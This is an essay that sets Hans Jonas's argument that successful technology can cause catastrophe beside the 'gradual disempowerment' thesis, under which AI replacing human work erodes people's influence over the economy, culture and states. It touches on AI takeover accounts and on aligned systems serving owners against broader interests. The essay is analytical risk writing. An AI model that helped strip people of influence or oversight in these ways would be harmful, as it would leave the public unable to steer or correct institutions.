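# Catastrophe through technological success: Hans Jonas and gradual disempowerment by AI

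## Jonas, and harm without malice or accident

Cell biologists had raised the hope of slowing human ageing, perhaps indefinitely, and in *Technology and Responsibility* the philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) asked what would follow if they succeeded. Each patient would gain years of life, and justice would seem to require that everybody have access to the treatment. But a population in which people die much later must also have fewer births, so the share of young people would fall, and if nobody died there could be no children. Jonas thought that long experience could not make up for the loss of people who see the world for the first time, though he added that he was neither predicting this outcome nor passing judgement on it. The case is unusual because the treatment works, the doctors mean well and every patient benefits, yet humanity as a whole may end up worse off.

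Jonas held that a technology can cause a catastrophe even when it works as intended. "Works as intended" means only that each device or treatment does what its makers and users want; nobody need have intended the combined effects. He also held that technology endangers humanity more through its success than through its failures. Some researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar arguments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), for instance, argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them.

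A second case from Jonas's essay is closer to the AI accounts, because in it people lose command of their own conduct. Doctors use drugs or implanted electrodes to relieve mental patients of distressing symptoms, which seems plainly good. Jonas wrote that it is easy to move from there to relieving society of its members' inconvenient behaviour. Schools might give pupils drugs that make them willing to learn, and firms might take an interest in treatments that improve their employees' performance. Jonas thought that even if everyone agreed to the treatment and it had no side effects, people would have replaced a human way of dealing with one another with a mechanism, and would have moved a step away from being responsible for what they do.

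This case is weaker than the ageing case in one respect, because somebody has to decide to extend the treatment from the clinic to the school, and a society could refuse. In the ageing case, the same use does both the good and the harm, so there is no separate step to refuse.

### Jonas and his imperative

Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish philosopher who studied under Martin Heidegger and wrote his doctorate on Gnosticism, a family of religious movements in late antiquity. He left Germany in 1933, the year Heidegger joined the Nazi party, and fought in the British army during the Second World War. Afterwards he learned that the Nazis had murdered his mother at Auschwitz. He taught in Canada and, from 1955, at the New School for Social Research in New York, and his work moved from Gnosticism to the philosophy of biology and then to ethics. As Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) recounts in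 *The Heuristics of Fear*, Jonas gave his ethics its fullest form only in 1979, in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, his first book in German since leaving the country. The English edition, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, followed in 1984. In the book, Jonas sought an ethics for people who depend on modern technology and cannot easily give it up, whom he called its "captive beneficiaries" (quoted in a review in the Claremont Review of Books).

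According to Jonas, earlier moral philosophers were concerned with how people treat those around them, through acts whose effects came soon and close by. They treated making and using things, except in medicine, as morally neutral. They held nobody responsible for the distant, unintended effects of a well-meant and competent act. Jonas argued that this was reasonable while human power was small, but not once technology could damage the whole biosphere and alter human beings themselves, with effects that reach far beyond the lives of those who act.

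He therefore proposed a new imperative, which he worded in several ways. One of the shorter versions is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." In another he asked for the permanence of "genuine human life", so bare survival would not have satisfied him. He was answering Immanuel Kant, whose categorical imperative requires people to act only on principles that could hold as a law for everyone. Kant's test is whether a principle is consistent, and Jonas pointed out that a person can consistently want a good life now even if it means humanity ends later. Kant's test therefore cannot forbid that choice. Jonas's rule concerns real effects instead, and he addressed it to public policy rather than private conduct. The ageing case shows why, since a single patient who declines the treatment has almost no effect on the population's age structure.

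In *Responsibility*, a book chapter on Jonas, Chernilo (2017) uses Jonas's biology to explain his argument that humanity should continue. Every organism works to keep itself alive, so its life has value for it. From this Jonas concluded that existence is better than non-existence, and that human beings, who alone can take responsibility for other life, have a duty to ensure that such responsibility continues to exist. Chernilo finds so direct an appeal to nature somewhat naive, even troubling, and many philosophers would deny that a duty can follow from a fact in this way. People who want humanity to continue for other reasons can still accept Jonas's rule, and on Chernilo's reading Jonas himself put the practical urgency ahead of agreement on foundations.

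To apply the rule, people have to judge distant effects they know little about. Jonas proposed doing this through the heuristics of fear, the practice of vividly imagining the worst a technology could do to future people, and letting that prospect stir one's feelings, to discover what is worth protecting. Fear was a starting point for him, "an extremely useful first word" in the search for the good, and Franzini Tibaldeo stresses that he did not base his ethics on it. Someone who gives such a warning, unlike an ordinary forecaster, hopes to make it false. This makes the warning hard to evaluate afterwards, because if the harm never comes, the warning may have prevented it or may have been mistaken from the start.

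### Misuse, accident and structure

Writers on AI ran into a related gap when they tried to classify the harms AI might do. In the Lawfare essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts mostly used two categories, misuse and accident. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as when someone fakes a video for political ends or builds a flying bomb that finds its own target. Accident means that an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding structural risk, the risk of harm that arises because a technology changes the situation in which people act, and with it their incentives.

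They object that the older categories, misuse and accident, both pick out the last step in a chain of causes, a culprit or a faulty system. Remedies then aim at that step, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous technology or punishment. They in effect suggest testing whether the risk would fall much if the one person nearest to the harm, such as a malicious user or an impatient engineer, behaved differently. It may in cases of misuse and accident, but in a structural case it would hardly change, because the pressures that produced the risk would still be there. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

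One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples is the outbreak of the First World War. European railways ran on interlocking schedules, which forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise their armies, and to mobilise completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions, made under great uncertainty, into a very large war. The railways worked as intended, and nobody had to misuse them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case helps explain how structural harm could arise but doesn't prove that it is common. Unlike in Jonas's cases, the harm arrived in a single crisis, although the railways had shaped military planning for years.

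Their AI example is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state feels safe from attack partly because it could still strike back after being hit. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and missile launchers, a state might fear losing that ability and escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war could be fought without any AI weapons.

Structure can also contribute to what looks like an accident. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off, fearing that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving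 unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in an online post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out negligence. A company that carelessly releases a dangerous system does not intend the harm, yet "accident" seems too kind a word for it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that people do assign blame for accidents, as they did to Boeing over the 737 MAX, and that "structural" sounds more like a way of saying that no one in particular was at fault. Both have a point, since the Uber engineers were under pressure but could still have chosen differently.

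Later writers have largely kept the threefold division while renaming its parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, groups the risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and includes effects on jobs and human autonomy among them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the categories misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and notes that systemic risks do not require any single AI system to behave badly. It also warns that the categories overlap, citing an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit cleanly into one category. Jonas's behaviour-control case belongs with the structural or systemic risks, since he excluded compulsion and side effects, roughly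 misuse and accident, from the start.

### AI in late 2026, and the terms for it

The AI in question is mostly general-purpose AI, software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the number of users at almost a billion, and by December it had passed a billion. The strongest systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859 and which was proved using AI in November 2026.

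Much of this work falls to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. An aligned AI reliably does what its developers or users want, so it corresponds to Jonas's treatment that works. A system that runs exactly as its programmers wrote it is still not aligned if they gave it the wrong goal, and the damage it then does is not harm from success. Kulveit and colleagues also call economies and states aligned when they give people what they want. Every AI agent in an economy might serve its own user faithfully while the economy as a whole served people badly.

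An AI takeover is a seizure of control by AI systems that act against human wishes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts conventional accounts, in which the systems seize control rapidly, with newer, gradual accounts. A takeover would end human influence, which is people's practical ability to steer, contest and revise what their institutions do. But people could also lose that influence while keeping all their formal powers.

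Imagine a town council that asks an AI agent to draft its budget. The agent is aligned and drafts well. As long as the councillors can follow its reasoning, argue with it and vote for something else, they have influence over the budget. After some years, the drafts have become too complicated for them to check, the staff who used to prepare budgets have left, and the council approves whatever the agent drafts. The councillors still vote, but they could no longer write a different budget if they wanted one.

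## Jonas's claim that success is the greater danger

The council in that example loses its influence even though every draft budget it receives is good. The success thesis is Jonas's general claim that success endangers humanity more than failure does. In texts from the 1960s to the 1980s, he argued at length that success can end in catastrophe, and much more briefly that it is a worse danger than failure. The two claims need different evidence.

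### Effects that add up

Jonas opened his 1973 essay with a chorus from Sophocles' play *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. People cross the sea in winter, plough the earth year after year and catch birds and fish in nets. None of this does lasting harm, because the earth never tires and the sea, as Jonas read the chorus, never runs out. Cities rose and fell, but these temporary changes seemed to offset one another and leave the human condition as it was. Ancient farmers did exhaust some soils, but Jonas was describing people's view of their own power, which they thought too small to upset nature.

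Jonas argued that modern technology has far-reaching effects, many of them irreversible. The effects are also cumulative. Many separate acts together change the conditions for every later act, so later users of a technology face a different choice from the first users. In the ageing case, the first patients would accept the treatment in a society with plenty of young people. Patients two generations later would live in a society that had already rearranged its pensions, careers and families around very long lives, which would make the treatment harder to refuse.

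Jonas concluded that experience offers little guidance, since people keep entering situations that nobody has been in before. In the extreme case, technological change could "consume the basis of the whole series", destroying whatever made it possible.

Jonas thought that people learn how to do something long before they learn what will happen when everyone does it, so predictive knowledge always lags behind technical knowledge. He concluded that people now have a duty to find out about distant effects and, where they cannot, to admit their ignorance and hold back.

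If the effects of technology outrun prediction, it is unclear how Jonas could know that they will be bad. He answered that people can at least know the effects will be extreme. They concern the condition of nature across the whole globe and the kind of creatures that will live there. He called this the "utopian" drift of technology, because ordinary decisions now grow into outcomes on a scale once found only in books about ideal societies, whether or not anyone planned them. In his 1979 book he added the rule that, in such cases, people should listen more to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of salvation (Theis 2019, *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*).

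The rule is a way to decide when people don't know what will happen. It is not evidence that doom is likely, and it is less decisive than it looks, because giving up a technology can also have large unforeseen effects. A country that refuses a new crop for fear of its distant effects may later need that crop to get through a drought.

### Why people do not simply stop

Jonas wrote that "nothing also entraps like success". He thought people would find it very hard to stop even after they noticed the harm from technology's cumulative effects, and his 1973 essay attributes this to a feedback of "functional necessity and reward". People build an artificial environment, and only the inventive abilities that produced it can keep it running, so they have to keep inventing. Success also brings them money, prestige and pride, which draw more effort into the same activities, and each success adds more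 to maintain and improve.

In the trap Jonas described, people depend on machines and also neglect their nontechnical abilities, because technical work attracts so much of the available money and esteem. They come to think of themselves chiefly as makers and to measure themselves by what they will be able to make next. Jonas believed that human power was growing while people's idea of what it means to be human was narrowing.

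Jonas had made a similar argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), which Franzini Tibaldeo quotes. He wrote that much technical effort goes into meeting emergencies that earlier technology created, and the rest into producing more things to enjoy. In this way, a society settles what it is living for without ever having discussed it. Jonas warned readers not to let the question "be decided by default". On Franzini Tibaldeo's reading, the goals for which people adopted a technology gradually become means of keeping the technological system going.

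Šimek (2014), in *Etika techniky podle Hanse Jonase*, draws on another of Jonas's essays to reconstruct why this should be true of modern technology in particular, when people have always used tools. Before the late eighteenth century, Jonas thought, technology was a stock of tools and skills that people possessed and used for familiar needs. The great classical cultures reached a sufficient level fairly early and then mostly went on using what they had, with no idea of permanent technical progress and no method for bringing it about. Modern technology is an ongoing enterprise with no such saturation point. Inventors find ways of doing things that nobody had wanted to do, and once these are on offer, people begin to want them and soon cannot manage without them.

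Šimek lists the pressures that Jonas held responsible for this restlessness. Growing populations need food. Firms compete, and people want profit, security and an ever better life. Large states depend on communications and transport to hold together, and more centralised states depend on them more. Theis adds that an innovation made in one place soon spreads everywhere else through communications that are themselves products of technology. Šimek also identifies an assumption that Jonas considered more fundamental than these pressures, that there will always be something new and better to discover. Jonas accepted that this might be only a belief, but he thought the science of his day supported it.

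Most of these pressures can be observed, and they vary. Competition is strong in some industries and weak in others, and birth rates have fallen in most countries since Jonas wrote. His account therefore makes entrapment more likely for some technologies than for others, but doesn't show that it happens with every technology.

### Two successes that multiply

In the fifth chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas applied the argument to industrial civilisation as a whole. The Baconian programme, named after the English philosopher Francis Bacon (1561–1626), is to seek knowledge that gives people power over nature and to use that power to improve human life. Jonas wrote that it threatens disaster less through its shortcomings than through "the magnitude of its success", which he saw as both economic and biological. People produce more goods with less labour and so consume more,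 while the population grows because more of them survive. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, describes the outcome as two offspring of technology that begin to devour each other, because more people, each wanting more, compete for dwindling resources.

An invented country can serve as an illustration (the figures are not Jonas's). It has one million people, and each uses 10 units of natural resources a year:

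- At the start, total demand is 1 million × 10 = 10 million units.
- If only consumption per head triples, demand is 1 million × 30 = 30 million.
- If only the population doubles, demand is 2 million × 10 = 20 million.
- If both happen, demand is 2 million × 30 = 60 million, six times what it was.

Suppose nature can replace 40 million units a year. The country could have tripled its consumption per person, or doubled its population, and stayed below that limit. Having done both, it uses 60 million, although no machine has broken down and nobody has behaved badly. Of the 50 million units of extra demand, 20 million exist only because the two changes were combined. They are what the second million people use above the old standard of living. Those who planned for higher consumption and those who planned for a larger population could each have done their sums correctly and still have missed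 this part.

The illustration leaves out the amount of nature needed for each unit of consumption. If engineers halved that amount, demand would fall from 60 million to 30 million and the country would be safe again. They would have to cut it by five-sixths to bring demand back to the original 10 million. Jonas's argument therefore also needs the claim that such reductions will not keep up with growth.

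Jonas tried to show that even successful engineering could not remove some limits. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he argued that the whole world could not live at the standard of the developed countries without exhausting fossil fuels. He thought nuclear fuels would not remove the limit either, because the heat they steadily gave off would change the climate. The example suits his thesis, since solving the fuel shortage would create the heat problem. But people's energy use would have to grow many times over before the heat had a large effect on the global climate, so this limit is distant.

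Biological success also makes economic success harder to give up. A society of constant size could decide at some point that it produced enough, but a growing one has to produce more just to keep everyone at the same standard of living. The larger population then depends on the methods that feed it.

### Three degrees of power

Jonas described this kind of dependence by distinguishing three degrees of power, in a passage from the same chapter (quoted in full in Rosół 2020, *The Notion of Power in Hans Jonas' Das Prinzip Verantwortung*). The first is people's power over nature, which seems inexhaustible to them. It grows into a second-degree power that has "wrested control of the first from the user's hands", so people keep using the technology whether or not they would still choose to. Jonas called for a third-degree power that would limit the second before a catastrophe did.

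Farming illustrates the three degrees. Farmers start using an artificial fertiliser and their harvests double, which is power over nature. Over the following decades, the population grows until it needs the larger harvests. The fertiliser is polluting the rivers, but no farmer can give it up without going bankrupt, and if all of them gave it up at once, people would starve. The technology now has power over its users. If the country could still move to cleaner methods in an orderly way, perhaps over twenty years, it would have the power that Jonas called for.

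Commentators disagree about what the second degree covers. Rosół takes it to be the use of tools, which some animals share, and the Claremont Review of Books takes it to be modern scientific technology in general. Jonas's own wording is narrower than either. The second degree begins only when people can no longer stop using a tool. Until then, the tool gives them power over nature, however strong it is. Knowing how powerful a technology is therefore helps little in judging whether it has reached the second degree. One would have to know what would happen to people who tried to stop using it.

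Jonas sometimes wrote as if power were itself the master. In the passage Rosół quotes, power dictates its own use to its "supposed owner" and turns him into a "compulsive executor". In the farming case, however, each farmer is bound by what the other farmers do and by the number of people to be fed. None of them can stop alone, although together they might stop gradually. On this reading, third-degree power is the ability to do jointly what nobody can do separately, and the argument does not depend on technology having a will.

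Jonas's position requires the compulsion to be incomplete, because asking people to limit themselves would be pointless if they could not help using their powers. Rosół stresses that Jonas neither wanted to go back to nature nor accepted that machines must rule. But Šimek reports a passage in which Jonas called technology's rise to power an anonymous revolution that nobody had planned and nobody could resist. Taken literally, this would leave no room for the third degree. Jonas was more careful in the 1973 essay, where he wrote that people are "almost compelled" to use their extreme powers, which leaves some room for self-limitation.

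### When the good use is the dangerous one

According to the preface of the German edition, the book's starting point is that the promise of modern technology has turned into a threat, or that a threat has become inseparably bound up with the promise (quoted in Gabriel 2018, *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*). The second wording fits the success thesis more exactly, because technology still delivers the promised benefits while the threat grows.

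In the preface to the English edition, Jonas compared this threat with nuclear war. He thought sane people could avoid a sudden nuclear war with relative ease because they are afraid of it. Avoiding one also deprives nobody of anything they use in daily life. He considered the peaceful and constructive use of technology much harder to counter, because everybody takes part in it and benefits from it. As "captive beneficiaries", people have a reason to continue and cannot easily stop.

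Jonas supported his claim that success is the *greater* danger mostly with this comparison. It covers only how hard each danger is to counter, not how likely each one is or how much it would destroy. People may fear a war, for example, and still end up in one unintentionally.

Jonas's 1982 essay *Technology as a Subject for Ethics* gives the theoretical reason why good intentions do not help. As Šimek sets out, Jonas listed five properties that make technology a special case for ethics: its effects are ambivalent, its use is hard to avoid, it reaches across the globe and far into the future, it goes beyond an ethics concerned only with human beings, and it raises metaphysical questions. The success thesis rests mainly on the first two.

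Jonas called technology ambivalent because even well-meant and legitimate use can add to a harmful trend when people use it on a very large scale, and not only because people can misuse it. An ordinary human ability such as speech is good in itself and does harm only when somebody abuses it, so the remedy for lying is to forbid lying and leave speech alone. In the farming illustration, the farmer who feeds a hungry district pollutes the same river as the farmer who wastes fertiliser on an ornamental lawn. A rule against waste would reduce the pollution, but if most of the fertiliser is needed, most of the pollution would remain. Jan Schmidt, in a handout on Jonas's book, also connects this inner ambivalence with the danger that lies in success.

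Jonas's other point was that people who have a technical capability generally end up using it. He thought a society's relation to its technology was more like a person's relation to breathing, which people have to do, than to speaking, which they can choose not to do. *A Filosofia da Tecnologia em Hans Jonas* (2025) treats the 1982 essay as the complement of an earlier one on what modern technology is. Jonas had already written in 1973 of powers "whose exercise is given with their existence", and remarked that the beginnings mostly look innocent because they are small. For example, a few firms may adopt a method that works on a small scale. Their rivals then have to follow, and after some years customers and suppliers have made plans that assume it.

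Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for this claim. Several states have had them for decades, but none has used one in war since 1945. One could reply that states constantly use them as a deterrent, and they have certainly built many. But Jonas would probably do better to restrict the claim to capabilities whose use brings a ready benefit and no immediate horror. This would also fit his preface, where fear holds people back from nuclear war but nothing comparable holds them back from consuming more.

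### Harm to what people are

The argument about consumption and population concerns survival, but Jonas's imperative requires more than survival. De Oliveira (2025) quotes him as saying that the integrity of the human essence is also at stake. If he is right, a technology could do catastrophic harm even if everyone stayed alive and well fed.

The clearest example is behaviour control, which Jonas discussed in the 1973 essay. He imagined drugs that make pupils willing to learn, and doctors who calm aggressive people by applying electricity to their brains or use direct stimulation to make people happy for no particular reason. He expected the authorities of large modern societies to find such methods extremely tempting because these societies have so much trouble keeping order. People would increasingly become what he called "programmed behavior systems".

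In one classroom, a teacher gives the pupils reasons to work, and some of them refuse. In another, every pupil has taken the drug and works quietly. An inspector who measured attention and marks would prefer the second classroom. Jonas was concerned with whether the pupils work for reasons they have weighed and could have rejected, which the inspector does not measure. He granted that it matters how smoothly a society functions, but he thought it mattered more what kind of individuals it consists of. As a society becomes easier to manage by reducing its members' autonomy, he thought, people must at some point ask whether the whole enterprise is still worthwhile.

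Polluting a river does not stop people from disliking dirty water, but people whose wishes the treatment has altered may be content with the treatment. The Claremont Review of Books relates that Jonas considered the objection that later generations might not complain about having lost their dignity, and replied that "the absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation." He thought their wishes could not settle the matter because an earlier generation might have produced those wishes. The reply is consistent, but it means that evidence that people are satisfied can no longer count against Jonas, so his case has to rest on an independent account of what a human being ought to be.

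Jonas argued this way again when he criticised the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, who hoped that technology would take over all drudgery, until people's jobs and their hobbies were the same thing. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas replied that this would be a loss. A hobby that has become a duty is no longer spontaneous, and the authorities would have to supervise it, which would limit people's freedom. Above all, people would know that what they were doing "does not really matter", since leaving it undone or doing it badly would have no real consequence. In this scenario, the technology succeeds completely, and people suffer because nobody needs their work.

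Many readers will not share this judgement. Nobody needs chess or an amateur choir to survive, yet people who take part in them do not seem to lack dignity. The behaviour-control case also raises doubts. A drug that helps someone concentrate may make them better able to act on reasons, while the older, "human" ways of keeping order have included beatings and prisons. Jonas admitted that it is hard to draw lines here, and Theis notes that he often wrote of the "true" human being but gave only a rough outline of what he meant. The idea is perhaps useful for identifying extreme cases, such as a population that doctors keep permanently content, but much less so for judging a pupil who takes a mild stimulant before an exam.

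### What the argument needs

Put together from these texts, the success thesis needs seven premises:

1. The effects of many separate, beneficial uses of a technology add together, and do not fade or cancel out.
2. The total can pass a limit beyond which it does grave and irreversible damage, either to the conditions of human life or to people's capacity for responsibility.
3. People cannot foresee this damage well enough, or early enough, to plan around it.
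4. Need, reward and competition keep people using the technology, and using it more, even once they begin to see the damage.
5. Neither better technology nor a political decision stops the process in time.
6. Humanity ought to continue, and to continue as a community of beings who can take responsibility.
7. Failure and misuse are lesser dangers than this one, all things considered.

Premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 are empirical. Premise 2 is empirical where it concerns rivers, fuel or climate, but where it concerns responsibility it also depends on a view about which changes in people count as damage. Premise 6 is a moral claim that no observation could establish. Premise 7 is partly empirical, since it compares how likely the dangers are and how easily people can prevent them, but it also requires a judgement about how bad each would be, such as how bad a nuclear war would be compared with a contented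 population that no longer acts for reasons of its own.

If the first five premises all held for even one technology of sufficient reach, that would be enough for a catastrophe through success. This makes the argument easier to defend, but it also means that evidence about farming or energy cannot settle whether the premises hold for any other technology.

Premises 3 and 5 are also slightly in tension, because the less people can foresee, the less sure they can be that no remedy will turn up. Jonas meant his rule about listening to the prophecy of doom for this situation, but the rule is a policy for dealing with uncertainty and does not reduce it.

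Premise 7 has the least support in Jonas's texts. He gave good reasons to think that people will find it harder to resist a benefit than to avoid a war. But a reader could accept the other six premises, and agree that success may one day ruin humanity, yet still think nuclear war is more likely to do so first.

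## The argument that people gradually lose influence to AI

Governments run schools partly because they need educated workers to tax, and firms pay wages because they cannot operate without staff. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen to these arrangements if AI could do the work instead. They conclude that people could gradually lose influence, which they call gradual disempowerment, even if no AI system plots against anyone and each does roughly what its owner wants. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published the paper in January 2025 and presented a shorter version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

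Put in order, the argument has five premises:

1. Institutions have served people largely because they needed people's work, consent or attention.
2. AI will offer a substitute for most of what people contribute, and the substitute will be cheaper, faster or better.
3. Competition will punish firms, media companies and states that keep people in roles AI could fill.
4. Once institutions need people less, the pressure to serve people weakens.
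5. The loss of influence may become irreversible, because people who lose it in one area also lose the means of defending it in others.

When readers challenged the paper online, one of its authors described its conclusion fairly modestly, saying that a long period of technological unemployment without breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation would tend to make civilisation serve people's interests worse and worse, and that people would find this hard to resist.

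### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, choose what to buy or go to court. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions are also implicitly aligned with people, meaning that they tend to serve people because they need them. They think this alignment is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

Passengers influence a town's bus company explicitly when they complain or take the train instead. But the company also needs drivers, so it cannot run a timetable that leaves them no time to sleep. The drivers live in the town, and would probably object if the company dropped the stop outside the hospital. If the buses start to drive themselves, passengers can complain as before and no rule has changed, but the company no longer faces pressure from its drivers, an influence that nobody designed and no regulation mentions.

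According to the argument, institutions already serve people badly in some ways, as when states wage wars and firms pollute. AI could make these faults worse because it may follow a bad incentive more effectively than people do. For instance, a lender that profits from confusing contracts currently employs some staff who explain the terms honestly or report the firm to a regulator. An AI system that writes and sells the contracts might do neither.

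Duvenaud gave a historical version of the first premise in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In his view, Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination were the most effective way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. If he is right, modern democracy is less a result of moral progress than people like to think, and a change in what states need could undo it.

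### The economy

Most people influence the economy through wages. They earn money by doing work that somebody needs, and their spending gives firms a reason to produce what they want. Earlier machines took over some tasks but raised the demand for human work elsewhere, so workers could eventually find other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete with people in almost all cognitive work, including any new jobs that appear.

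Luke Drago illustrates the difference in *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay that he and Rudolf Laine later reworked into a 2025 series of the same name. In his example, a company gives its analysts laptops, which make the analysts more productive but are useless without them. Some years later, the company can buy an AI agent that does an analyst's work better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than a person costs. The company first stops hiring beginners, then dismisses most of its other analysts when times are bad. A rival that keeps its analysts out of loyalty has to charge more than its competitors.

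According to Kulveit and colleagues, several things besides price would speed up the switch. A firm can copy an AI system almost at once, whereas a new engineer needs years of training. Laws take time to catch up with what the systems do. People also act on what they expect. If students and agencies think AI will soon overtake translators, fewer students will study languages and agencies will stop training juniors, so human translation will get worse before AI has overtaken it.

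As wages shrink relative to other income, consumers have less influence over what the economy produces. Drago expects companies to trade increasingly with one another, in land, energy, computing power and data centres. A maker of children's shoes would then find it harder to raise money than a maker of cooling equipment. He also argues that teaching jobs aren't guaranteed even if parents still want human teachers, because somebody has to pay for the school, and the state's economic reason for paying was that pupils would become productive workers.

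There are two obvious ways for people to keep an income without wages, but both make their economic position depend on the state. The first is to own shares in the AI companies. A reader of the paper argued in the online discussion that AI-run companies would pass most of their surplus to shareholders, as companies do now. This would mostly help people with large holdings, and only if courts continued to enforce shareholders' rights. The second is for governments to tax AI and pay everybody a basic income. Duvenaud thinks many citizens would then become something like full-time activists, because they could get ahead only by persuading the government to give them more.

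Employment data do not yet show whether wages have begun to lose this role. The premise is about AI that can replace most workers. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress towards such AI.

### Culture

Culture here means the ideas, stories and habits that people pass on. Until recently, people made all of it and selected it, since a song or political doctrine survived only if enough people remembered and repeated it. This limited how harmful an idea could be to the people who held it. The Shakers, for example, a Christian group that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost died out.

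AI systems can now write songs and doctrines, and recommendation systems determine who comes across them. People also form attachments to AI companions, which may influence what they believe and value. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI creates and selects more of culture, ideas could spread without being good for people or even particularly popular with them. If AI agents also read and act on what other agents write, some ideas could circulate with no human audience. Culture might change too quickly for people to find out which new habits were harmful before the next ones arrived.

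Competition works here much as it does in the economy. A newspaper whose editors choose stories they consider important may lose readers to an app that learns what each reader cannot resist. In its profile of the problem, 80,000 Hours describes how media companies could start by making addictive entertainment and end up with persuasion technology that shapes elections.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a good objection to this part of the argument: people exploited by AI products will visibly do badly, while those who choose helpful ones will gain status and influence. Others, including the next generation, will then copy the people who are doing well. Something like this has probably happened with smoking, but it took decades, and it worked because cigarettes stayed much the same while people learned about their effects. Imitation may be too slow if the product changes every month.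 It would also be less useful if success depended mainly on owning AI companies, because the most successful people would then not be the ones with the healthiest habits.

The paper's case still seems weakest on culture. Even after media companies replace their writers with AI, they need an audience, so people keep some influence as long as their attention is valuable. To a company funded by advertising, that attention is valuable only while the audience has money to spend.

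### The state

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and voters. In each role, people can withhold something.

Even a dictator needs the consent of many armed people, because soldiers can refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917, troops whom the government had sent against demonstrators joined them instead, and the Tsar abdicated within days. Automated weapons and AI surveillance would reduce a government's need for such consent. Aligning these systems would not help, because the more reliably a government's weapons obey it, the less its citizens can count on a refusal.

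Officials have similar powers on a smaller scale. They can leak a document, resign, or make an exception for a family that the rules did not foresee. A government that replaces them with AI decides faster and more consistently but loses these checks. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions hand decisions to AI partly because a system with a stated objective looks fairer than an official using personal judgement. This appeal is strongest in matters too complex for anyone to check, so people may trust the system most where they are least able to find its mistakes.

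Voting can lose its effect without being abolished. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Rose Hadshar discussed a future United States in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes the information that voters receive.

In that picture some human beings are still in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expresses doubt that the leaders of states and AI companies could also lose power, unless their AI systems were misaligned. Kulveit and colleagues think these leaders could lose power even if their AI systems were aligned. In the online discussion, one of them argued that chief executives and prime ministers already serve the institutions they lead at least as much as they direct them. A leader who reduced growth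 or military strength by overruling the AI systems might lose office to one who did not.

This is plausible for a chief executive whom shareholders can dismiss, but much less so for a dictator who personally controls the army's AI systems. The argument is therefore more convincing as an explanation of how most people lose influence than of how everyone does.

### A worked example: the state that stops living on wages

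Taxes are the easiest part of the argument to put into numbers. Kulveit and colleagues give no figures, so the country, currency and all the numbers below are invented.

The government collects 100 billion crowns a year, including 60 billion from taxes on labour. It could save 10 billion a year by cutting schools, clinics and courts. But over time, people would become less healthy and less skilled, and would earn a quarter less. Labour taxes would then fall by a quarter, or 15 billion a year, leaving the government 5 billion a year worse off. Even ministers who cared nothing for the public would have a financial reason to keep funding these services.

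Now suppose that AI companies take over more and more of the work and pay more and more of the tax, while total revenue stays at 100 billion:

| Revenue from labour taxes | Saved by neglect | Lost in labour taxes | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 billion | 10 billion | 15 billion | −5 billion |
| 40 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion | 0 |
| 5 billion | 10 billion | 1.25 billion | +8.75 billion |

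The government has lost its financial reason to look after people by the time labour supplies 40% of its revenue, long before that share falls to 5%. It can reach that point without anyone making a decision, and it may keep the schools open for years afterwards out of habit or conviction.

The government also has a new group to please, because AI companies supply the other 95 billion at the end of the process. If a law to protect residents from the noise and water use of data centres led the companies to pay a tenth less, the government would lose 9.5 billion. It would lose only 0.5 billion if a law that favoured the companies reduced revenue from labour taxes by a tenth.

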